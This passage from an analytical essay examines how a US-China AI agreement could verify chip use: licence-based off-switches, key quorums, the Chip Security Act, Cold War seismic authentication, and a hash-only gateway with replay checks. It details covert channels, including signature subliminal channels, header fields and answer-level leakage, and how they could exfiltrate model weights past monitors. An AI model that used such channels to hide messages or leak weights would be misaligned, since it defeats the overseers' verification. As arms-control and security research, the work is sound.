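This is also close to the worst case for Beijing. Chinese data centres would depend on a regular foreign signature, and because the allowance starts at zero, chips that lost power during a dispute would stay off until the authoriser signed again. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, the chips would never run again, which is why Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. He also suggests that licences last for days, to give engineers time to repair a broken connection. A longer licence would leave the host more time to negotiate, but a cheating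 host could use that time to finish a training run.

| Design | What the verifier learns | If the verifier stops responding | If the host stops cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay-based location check | The chip's maximum distance from a server | The chip keeps running | The chip keeps running at an unconfirmed location |
| Signed usage report | What the chip has run, as far as its record goes | The chip keeps running | The chip keeps running, but reports are missing |
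| Operating licence | Roughly how much the chip has run | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |

A basic operating licence reveals less than a usage report, because the authoriser sees how often the chip's licence needs renewal but not what the chip computes. A government might therefore prefer the licence if it cared only about secrecy, but would prefer the report if it cared only about shutdown. Beijing has complained about both disclosure and shutdown, so it would have to decide which concerns it more.

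### How a reporting chip could become a disabling one

Firmware updates are the most direct route from reporting to control. Before designing the embedded version, Petrie and others proposed a firmware off-switch that would use security hardware already in chips, because it would be the fastest to deploy. Petrie now thinks the firmware version could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack. A Chinese regulator would conclude from the proposal that an update might turn a chip sold for reporting into one that needs a licence to run.

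If the host refuses an update, known security holes stay open, and new software may not run on the old firmware. The verifier may also stop accepting reports from the old version, which could be justified if the update fixes a flaw that lets owners falsify reports.

The signing keys carry the same risk, since a promise to use them only for reporting rests on the holder's good behaviour.

Revoking a chip's certificate is a less direct way to disable it, because the chip would still compute. But if the agreement let only chips with valid reports operate, China would have to switch the chip off or break the agreement. The seller could therefore use the treaty to get a chip shut down even if the hardware had no off switch. Negotiators could address this by requiring an inspection after a revocation, rather than an immediate shutdown.

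The seller can also withhold drivers, security patches and spare parts. This works slowly, but it works even on chips that have no verification mechanism. China already runs this risk with every H200 it imports, though a treaty might oblige it to keep the chips in service.

Beijing could rule out some kinds of switch with fairly simple tests. It could run a sample of chips for six months, disconnected from every network. Chips that still worked at the end could not have needed a licence renewal in that time. The test would not find a switch that waits for a secret message, but Beijing could guard against such messages by controlling what reaches the chips. Petrie's point that isolated chips are hard to reach is reassuring here, because isolation would block an American off signal to a Chinese ministry's chips as well as to smugglers' chips.

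The test could still miss a hidden timer that runs for longer than the test, or a trigger that arrives inside ordinary data, such as a user's question to a chatbot. Only examining the circuits and firmware could address those possibilities.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is a one-way data path, a link built with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Reports could leave the data centre, but no command could come back along the same link. A delay-based location check needs a round trip, so it could not use this link. Usage reports could still be sent this way, though the verifier would need another way to deliver its random number. A member of the host's staff might type the number in each day, which would be slow but easy to watch.

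The one-way link protects only the monitoring channel. A data centre that serves customers must receive data from outside, so a hidden trigger could still arrive through its ordinary connection. A cluster used only for training could be cut off much more completely, so the remedy suits the computing that would matter most to a treaty.

Another remedy is to let China, as the host, approve updates. In the simplest form, Chinese engineers would examine each firmware update before installing it, which they can do on existing chips to the extent that Nvidia lets them see the code. A stronger form would need chips that run only firmware signed by both the vendor and China. China could then veto updates, and Washington would worry that it might block fixes for flaws it could exploit. A deadline could limit the damage. If China had not approved a security fix within, say, 60 days, the verifier could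 treat reports from the affected chips as unreliable and ask for an inspection, but could not force China to install the update.

If both governments held keys, neither could change the firmware alone. But the chip would have to be built to recognise both keys. Petrie would fix the authoriser's public key in the circuits during manufacture to prevent later tampering. That would also fix the choice of authoriser for the life of the chip, so the parties could not simply substitute a new key if relations changed or a key leaked. Existing Nvidia chips are built to accept Nvidia's key, so a two-key arrangement would require new hardware.

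### How many parties must agree before chips stop

If an agreement did include an off switch, it could require several parties' consent before anyone used it. Petrie suggests requiring a quorum of independent parties to use the authorisation keys, so that a thief with one key could not issue licences. But a quorum can also make a political shutdown easier, because chips that need new licences would stop working if enough parties refused to issue them.

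Suppose *n* parties hold keys and a chip needs signatures from *k* of them to keep running. The chip stops when *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. If the United States and China are the only parties and both must sign, either government could stop every covered chip in the other's country by refusing. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to steal enough keys to keep a chip running without permission, but it also reduces the number of refusals needed to shut the chip down.

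If either government's signature is enough, neither can shut down the other's chips, but each can also keep licensing its own indefinitely, so the switch cannot enforce anything. Adding a third key-holder and requiring two signatures could solve this. China could always sign for its own chips, so they would stop only if both the United States and the third party refused. With five key-holders and two signatures required, all four of the others would have to refuse. The arrangement depends on the other key-holders being independent, and Beijing would have little faith in a panel of American allies.

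Chips could instead run by default and stop only on an order signed by several parties. That would suit the host, since a lost key or a broken connection would not stop its chips. But a host that intended to cheat could disconnect its chips so that the order never arrived. The basic trade-off with remote enforcement seems to be that a switch a determined host cannot evade has to stop chips by default, which leaves an honest host exposed to other people's refusals and mistakes.

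### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks, shows how far Congress has gone towards separating reporting from control. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025 and offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the revised text in full.

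The amendment defines a chip security mechanism so broadly that it need not involve the chip. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and includes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with American headquarters that keeps control of them, or from another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
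- location checks in which chips answer a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the department decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chips.

Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a mechanism of this kind for advanced data-centre chips exported to any foreign country, and could vary it by region and by customer. Chips sold lawfully to China would therefore seem to need one. The amendment explicitly excludes chips in the United States, so the law could not by itself provide a check that binds both sides.

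Under the clause on kill switches, the section does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) But the clause would not ban kill switches. Nvidia could still build one, and the department would keep its other powers under export control law. A similar clause keeps the section from mandating location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

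A supporter of the bill can fairly argue that it does not require a backdoor and that an exporter could comply through audits alone if the department agreed, but not that it forbids backdoors. Critics argue that any new channel into a chip gives attackers something to exploit. In a partial concession to them, the amendment requires the department to study whether further mechanisms might introduce "new vulnerabilities". The wording on cybersecurity has also become looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July 2025, referred to mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the word "meaningfully" was added later.

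That earlier document also included two studies that the 2026 amendment omits. One was on methods for verifying workloads, which a treaty would need. The other was on ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which could have led to remote disablement. The amendment keeps a broader programme of study, in which the department would assess possible enhancements within two years and then annually for three years. The assessments would cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the department thought appropriate to counter unauthorised use. The department could then make enhanced mechanisms compulsory. A suspicious reader in Beijing would notice that this leaves room for a kill switch to return, although the department would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

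The feasibility of the location checks is less disputed in private than in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

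In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill as too weak. She says that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and that enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. She also wants the bill to require, rather than just permit, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, because the record could later help to verify a treaty. It probably could, but China would hardly welcome a treaty database that began as a list for catching smugglers, at least without a legal pledge to keep the two uses separate.

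The bill has had little trouble in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, and The Lobby News' tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records the vote as 42–0. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, spoke of keeping exported chips away from the Chinese military. By July, senators planned to add the bill and two other chip measures to their version of the defence bill, according to unnamed sources in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

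Support grew in November after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* that leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law in early December, but its final wording could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

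One of the accompanying measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. If both pass, American law would promote location checks in the newest chips while keeping those chips out of China. Chinese engineers would then have few legal opportunities to examine the technology in the chips that matter most.

### What a treaty loses without an off switch

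The case for keeping some power to disable chips is strongest for an agreement meant to prevent an irreversible event. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building it until it is safe.

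The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The limit is so low because a large cluster could reach the banned threshold quickly. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. At half that capacity, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the threshold, 10,000 would need a little over two days, and 100,000 would need less than six hours.

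At these speeds, reports alone may not leave enough time to stop a violation. Suppose a government openly breaks the agreement by starting a banned run on 10,000 declared chips. Daily reports would probably reveal the run before it ended, but two days is very little time for diplomats to respond, let alone for sanctions to hurt. Once the run is over, the government can copy the finished model to other machines, and no later penalty will undo the training. Refusing to renew a 12-hour licence could stop the run partway through, but a licence lasting several days might not expire in time.

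The loss is greater with hidden chips, which send no reports. Without licences to stop them, the verifier has to find them through intelligence, whistleblowers and records of chip sales.

These are serious losses, but an off switch would recover only part of them. Millions of chips without one are already in use, and China could build its own chips without one. A switch might also make a crisis worse, because a government that feared a sudden shutdown would have reason to act first. An equal agreement would also require American data centres to depend on a signature that China could help to withhold. Congress seems very unlikely to accept that, since it has been unwilling to apply even location checks to chips at home.

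The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a clause on deactivating chips, but deactivation wouldn't require a remote switch. The agreement could oblige the host to cut the power itself, with inspectors on site to confirm that the chips were off. Inspectors would already be there, because the draft would initially give them continuing physical access to chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms. A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement, so China would have a seat where the parties discussed orders to deactivate chips.

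A host could still refuse to switch off the chips, but inspectors would know within hours, and the other side could respond by resuming its own training, imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. This arrangement gives up the power to stop a government determined to break the agreement, but keeps a quick and fairly unambiguous warning. It also removes the possibility that Beijing has objected to most consistently, that someone in another country could switch off its computers.

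## Limiting what a check reveals

Even if nobody abroad can switch a chip off, it may still send its owner's secrets to other countries. The verifier, in turn, worries that the owner will alter the chip's reports before they reach the verifier. American engineers faced both problems in the early 1970s, when they were designing seismic stations to put on Soviet soil.

### Seismic stations in Soviet boreholes

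The seismic stations were meant to check compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments in a borehole would record tremors and send the readings to the United States. Washington had to be sure that Soviet technicians had not replaced readings from an explosion with data from a quiet period, while Moscow wanted assurance that the equipment sent only seismic readings. Encrypting everything would have satisfied Washington, but the Soviets could not have read the messages.

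The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He wrote in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that this was apparently the first time anyone had needed to authenticate messages without keeping them secret. In 1972 he and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from all the readings with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once, but could not check the code until the Americans gave them the key for that block. They could then recompute the code and see that it matched.

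Both sides relied on the difficulty of finding a key that would turn given data into a given code. To forge readings, the Soviets would have had to work out the key from the data and codes they had seen. To hide a message in the code, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the genuine readings into the code they wanted. Shorter blocks, each with its own key, cut the Soviets' wait to roughly the time of a satellite round trip. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes equipment that authenticated data one second at a time and destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise it from the borehole.

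Public-key cryptography, which uses one key to sign a message and another to check it, eliminated the wait. The station would keep the signing key, and the Soviets could hold the checking key from the start and examine each message before letting it leave. But if a station reported an illegal test, Moscow could tell the United Nations that the Americans, who also knew the signing key, had invented the report. Simmons solved this with a chain of devices. The host, the monitor and any arbiter would each build one, and each device would authenticate the data with a key that only its builder knew, so nobody could forge a report without everyone else's help. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper on the finished scheme, concludes that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed.

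Nvidia's attestation resembles the version before the chain, because a third country could not tell a genuine report of a violation from one that Washington had forged with the company's help.

### A hidden message inside a valid one

Simmons then found that a sender can hide information even in messages the host can read. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) gives a simple example. Suppose every message has two encrypted forms, and the host's key decrypts both to the same text. Whichever form arrives, the host finds exactly the readings it expected. A receiver who knows about the pair learns one extra bit from which form the sender chose. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

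Even a few bits can matter. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviets count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden messages, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

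Digital signatures can hide much more than one bit because many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. In both schemes that Simmons examined in 1985, about a third of a signed message carried the open text, another third protected it against forgery, and the signer could fill the last third with a hidden message as long as the open one. Detecting the hidden message was as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Another cryptographer soon broke one of the two schemes, but the principle still held, and by 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature.

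A signed report from an AI chip could have the same weakness, even if the host could read every word of it. If 100,000 chips each sent one report a day with 200 hidden bits, they would leak 2.5 megabytes a day in total. Extracting a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 1,100 years, so signatures are a poor way to steal models. But 50 bits can give a position on Earth to within about a metre, and 128 bits can hold an encryption key. Nobody has shown that Nvidia's signatures carry hidden data, but Beijing could not tell whether they do by reading the reports.

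*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes a way to keep a sender from hiding messages in what it transmits, with treaty verification as one of the main uses. The host helps produce the messages instead of only reading them. For a signature, the sender commits to a random number, the host supplies another, and the signature has to use the product of the two. The sender can't choose the result, so it can't hide a message there, and the receiver can still check that the signature is genuine. Desmedt considered this less practical than his method for authenticating a message once, through an exchange of questions and answers. A chip's maker would also have to build the host's contribution into the signing process. The method covers only digital content, so a device could still signal through slight changes in timing or signal strength unless the host dealt with those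 separately.

### A verdict in place of a measurement

An accurate report can also reveal too much, as nuclear weapons inspectors have long known. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A more detailed radiation measurement can confirm that an object is a warhead, but it can also reveal how the warhead is built.

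An information barrier limits what a check reveals by putting a sealed processor between the detector and the inspector. The processor compares the measurement with a standard that both sides have agreed on, then shows the inspector a green or red light but not the measurement itself.

Even with the barrier, the host has to trust that the box stores nothing, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, a project list from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, includes work from 2026 on detecting tampering in radiation detectors.

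An AI agreement could use the same principle, with a sealed computer that examined code and data and returned only a pass or a fail. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance, because a verifier free to choose them could learn a lot from simple answers. For example, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify a model's size from among a million possibilities.

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography, rather than a physical box, to show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Such proofs are far too slow for this purpose. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that, by extrapolation, would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for one answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a fairly small model. Practical designs therefore record everything in a form the verifier can't read, and check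 a sample later.

### A gateway that sends only hashes

In June 2026 Cankaya and four colleagues applied these ideas to AI data centres in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which cites Simmons and later work on active wardens. They describe a gateway meant both to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work and to give the verifier nothing readable. It handles traffic in five steps.

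1. Everything entering or leaving the data centre passes through one monitored point. The gateway sits just inside the place where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet, so it normally handles readable traffic.
2. The gateway overwrites the free fields in packet headers. A header contains details such as port numbers, some of which the sender can choose, so an operator could use them as a code. Predictable values would make connections easier to hijack, so the gateway inserts random ones that the two sides generate together.
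3. It holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. To prevent codes based on how many packets are sent or in what order, it can also fix the number per connection and the sequence of connections.
4. It hashes the contents in groups of packets. The parties can choose the size of a group.
5. It sends the hashes, and only the hashes, to the verifier along a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre, which simply divides the beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

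The random values in the second step come from a procedure called a coin flip. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, so it can't change the number after seeing the other side's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. If the prover's bits are 0110 and the verifier's are 1100, the result is 1010, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is unpredictable as long as either number was random, so an honest side is protected even if the other cheats. The devices prepare these values in bulk so that packets don't have to wait.

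No processor in this design needs to be trusted by both sides. The prover has the original traffic, so it can compute every hash itself, compare the results with its copy from the splitter, and detect even a single byte added by the verifier's hash processor. That processor could still leak information by varying when it sends each hash, so a device controlled by the prover re-times the hashes. The verifier uses a second splitter to confirm that this device has not altered them. Both sides can also check that the traffic leaving the gateway contains the random values they generated.

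They do have to agree that the splitters are only splitters. Confirming this is much easier than confirming that a chip with billions of transistors does only what its maker claims, because a splitter has no software and does not compute anything.

But a hash conceals data only if the data are hard to guess. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model might produce and see which one matched. A specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses per second could test about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, that is enough to recover a sequence of almost seven tokens. One suggestion is to send at least ten tokens at a time, or to hash something like 100 packets together, which would make guessing impractical. The verifier would probably still learn roughly how busy the data centre was from the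 number of hashes.

### What random challenges would catch

The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the prover for the records behind them. A replay facility, whose location and guards both governments accept, then reruns the declared work and checks that the output gives the same hash.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random challenges find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records. If 0.1 percent of records are false, a verifier who makes 3,200 challenges has about a 96 percent chance of catching the misreporting. An operator who misreported at this rate through two such audits would have about one chance in 600 of escaping both.

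Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. If only 0.01 percent of records were false, the same 3,200 challenges would find one just 27 percent of the time, and the verifier would need about 32,000 to get back to 96 percent. One false record among a billion would almost certainly go undetected. Sampling therefore favours the verifier when a violation takes weeks of computing that the operator has to disguise as ordinary work, but not when the violation is a single short message.

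A hidden training run might not produce any false records, since nothing has to leave the building while it is under way. A verifier using the gateway can still rule one out if the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' available time, because too little time would be left for anything else. This argument is weak for a cluster that is idle half the night, where the verifier would need other evidence, such as power readings or taps on the cables between servers.

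### The leak in the model's own answers

The gateway can overwrite a header without anyone noticing, but it can't freely rewrite a chatbot's answers. Those answers vary slightly even when the model, question and random settings are the same, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences between an original answer and its replay. An operator could use that tolerance to hide data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the amount that could be hidden this way at about 0.1 bit per token, some 200 times less than without a replay check.

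Even so, the leak could be large across a whole cluster. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out 400 million tokens per second and could leak up to 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would leak in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which every chip is answering customers at full speed and the operator controls every answer. If the operator tampered with only one answer in 100, the transfer would take about 230 days.

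The other gaps are tiny by comparison. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the timing of each interrupted answer, but at a normal failure rate this would leak about one kilobit a day. Trying to stop every last bit is probably futile, according to the paper. So once the leak in the answers was closed, the gateway could prevent an operator from removing a large model quickly, but it could not block a short message that a hidden experiment had worked.

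Customers can type anything, so the design does not limit secret messages going into the data centre, including a hidden shutdown trigger.

### Making a replay match exactly

Answers vary because computers round numbers. Adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total, and the order in which an AI chip adds depends on things like how many customers it is serving. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness.

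A verifier can check a provider's answers despite this noise. A language model scores every possible next token, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier generate the random numbers from the same starting value, or seed, they should pick the same token unless two totals are almost equal. When their choices differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the token the verifier picked.

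The researchers tested this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect a provider secretly substituting a heavily compressed version of the model within 300 tokens, while subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000. With the largest model, mixing results from two generations of Nvidia chips made the smallest changes undetectable, but combining the scores differently made them detectable again. Chips from different makers would probably differ more, so a verifier replaying the work on another company's chips might have to tolerate more deviation and accept a larger leak.

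Exact replay would remove the tolerance. If the hardware is the same and the software always adds in the same order, the results are identical to the last bit. The verifier can then run the model once and check that the results match exactly, and an operator who altered even one token would fail. The leak of 0.1 bit per token would fall towards zero. Karvonen and colleagues expect that commercial users will still need statistical checks, because providers use different chips and software, but two governments could require uniform software in an agreement. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already shown that exact replay is feasible. In April 2026 it published software that makes the results of one of its leading models exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

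Uniformity would require the prover to log which requests the chips processed together, the software versions and the seeds. The replay facility would need either identical chips or software that imitates them perfectly, and nobody has yet built such software for a whole AI system. So if the monitored chips came from Nvidia, the replay chips would probably have to come from Nvidia too. Cankaya has proposed tapping the replay chips' connections as well, so that nobody would have to trust them.

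The experiments covered models answering questions, not models in training, and the gateway's numbers also assume a data centre that serves customers. A training cluster sends out far less data, which should make its traffic easier to check, but someone would still have to show that a long training run can be verified by replaying samples of it. In either case, the replay facility needs the model itself, which is the prover's most valuable secret. The verifier sees only hashes from the gateway, but it has some influence over the facility that holds the model.

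### From a design to a working device

When the paper appeared, the gateway's logic had run only in a simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. An operator could reduce the load on each gateway by dividing the traffic among many of them, and other engineers have built devices that clean up packet headers on links of 100 gigabits per second. According to the paper, a small team could probably build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody knows how well the complete device would withstand specialists trying to defeat it.

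Storage is a smaller obstacle. The prover has to keep the original data for as long as the verifier may ask about them, because a hash can't be checked without them. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the same cluster would produce 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost.

The building is harder to secure than the gateway. Off-chip monitoring depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave, but a computer can also send signals by radio, through the power lines or by changes in heat, and a person can walk out with a disk. Somebody therefore has to watch the site, and Chinese officials would have to let foreign inspectors do so or agree on somebody else. Beijing wouldn't have to trust the hardware as much with off-chip monitoring, but it would have to allow more access to the premises.

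### What each side would learn

| Method | What the verifier learns | What the host can see | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed on-chip reports | The chip's identity and software and, if the maker builds such a record, what the chip has run | The readable part of each report | For the host, whether the signature hides a message. For the verifier, whether anyone has forged the report |
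| Gateway tap | Hashes, the approximate volume of traffic, and whether sampled records match their replay | Every hash sent, and which records the verifier challenges | Whether the cluster did hidden work that sent out very little |
| Power sensors | How hard the cluster is working, and perhaps what kind of work it is doing | The same readings, if the meter sends them unencrypted | Which model or data the cluster used |

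A power meter in a Chinese data centre would most closely resemble the old seismic station. The host could read everything it sent, and the verifier would need proof that nobody had altered the readings. The monitoring stations for the later test-ban treaty combine several protections, including signed data and switches that reveal a break-in, according to slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2014). Analysts also compare each station with the rest of the network. A verifier could similarly compare the power readings with network traffic, and seek an explanation if a cluster drew full power all night while sending almost nothing to customers.

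At declared sites, a gateway combined with power meters could probably do most of what an agreement would require of a vendor-built mechanism. Beijing would not have to accept Nvidia's signatures as evidence, and Washington could stop worrying that China had extracted a signing key from a chip it holds. The equipment would also work with any maker's chips, though like signed reports it would not detect hidden data centres.

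On-chip records would still have one advantage because they can describe work inside the cluster that never reaches the gateway. Taps between the servers might eventually do the same. Until someone tests those taps, negotiators could admit Nvidia's reports as supporting evidence, on the understanding that a suspicious report justifies a replay or an inspection but does not prove a violation.

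## Inspection by China, by both sides or by a third country

A Chinese laboratory can already buy an Nvidia chip, cut it open and photograph the circuits. But without the design files, it would struggle to tell an ordinary circuit from a hidden one among an H100's 80 billion transistors. Gateways and power meters need inspection too, but they can have far fewer parts.

The inspector's main worry is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during design or manufacture. Baker and colleagues divide the inspection into four steps. The maker discloses the design, the inspector confirms that the disclosed design is the real one, specialists test it for weaknesses, and somebody fixes or works around what they find. Every layer, from software down to circuits, needs all four steps, because a Trojan in the circuits can falsify the output of uncompromised software.

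Checking the equipment is easier when the verifier owns it, since the verifier can buy from suppliers it trusts or run the same calculation on several makers' devices and compare the answers. It is hardest when the equipment comes from a distrusted supplier and the prover keeps it. An American mechanism inside a Chinese data centre has both problems, because Beijing distrusts the supplier and Washington distrusts the owner.

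### From design files to a finished chip

Engineers write a chip's logic as code. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the shapes that the factory prints in each layer of the chip. An inspector who has all three can read the code, check that the layout matches the netlist, and prove mathematically that small parts of the design behave as specified. Repeating the conversion is a poor check because the software may produce a different result each time, and converting one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

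Designers also buy ready-made blocks from other companies, and a malicious block could enter the chip without the designer's knowledge. Much hardware security research assumes the designer is honest but the factory may not be. Beijing would have to suspect the designer as well, so proof that a chip matches Nvidia's files would show only that the factory built the chip Nvidia ordered.

Nvidia has no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most design companies now depend on offshore factories, and rates the danger of hardware Trojans when suppliers collude. A factory engineer acting alone would have to work out where a malicious change would be useful, but a colluding designer could explain this to them. For Beijing, the relevant case is one where Washington has pressured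 both companies.

Inspectors could watch the factory at work or take finished chips apart. In delayering, a laboratory strips off one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the images with the chip's design files. Puschner and colleagues tested a version of this comparison in 2023 on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. They altered the design files in 40 places, and their software found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all in the 28 nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. This is an impressive result for older chips, but Nvidia's AI chips use a much finer process.

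Some changes are harder to photograph. In 2013 researchers showed that a factory could sabotage a circuit without adding or moving any part of it, by altering only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. They weakened a random-number generator, and it still passed its tests. Inside an AI chip, such a generator could produce signing keys that an outsider could guess. A year later another team showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopant changes if the inspector examines the right layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which cites both experiments, examines how suitable standard cells are for Trojans.

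When TSMC or an outside firm packages the processor with its memory, someone could substitute a different die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. X-rays can reveal an extra die or one of the wrong shape, but a good copy would look normal until someone opened the package. Routine electrical tests compare a chip's outputs with the expected ones, so they would miss a Trojan that activates only on a rare signal. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out that such tests give little protection against a change that leaves normal behaviour intact.

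Inspectors can check firmware by reading the source code, building the program themselves and comparing its hash with the one the chip reports. But firmware helps to produce that report, so malicious firmware could supply the hash of a harmless version. Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the first code to run. That code is short, and the factory often burns it in permanently, so nobody can swap it later through a software update, but nobody can repair it either.

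Britain's experience with Huawei shows that the matching step can be difficult even with the vendor's help. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff could examine its source code for the British authorities. The centre found faults, but its oversight board repeatedly reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Britain still ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2020, after American sanctions had disrupted the company's chip supply. Beijing could reasonably conclude that opening a product to inspection doesn't secure its acceptance. The case could also persuade Washington that reading source code is not enough.

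Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of checks in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* because no single technique gives enough protection. They reserve the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds that malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, altered dopants and substituted dies can't be patched once the chips are in use. These points favour spending most of a treaty's inspection budget on the root of trust and any separate monitoring device, since even a perfect inspection of one stage leaves the others open to tampering.

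### What destructive sampling can find

Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. If 1 percent of a large shipment is altered and inspectors delayer 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding an altered chip. At $30,000 a chip, they would destroy $9 million of hardware. A government could afford that, though the laboratory work would add to the cost.

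| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95 percent chance of detection | Value of those chips at $30,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
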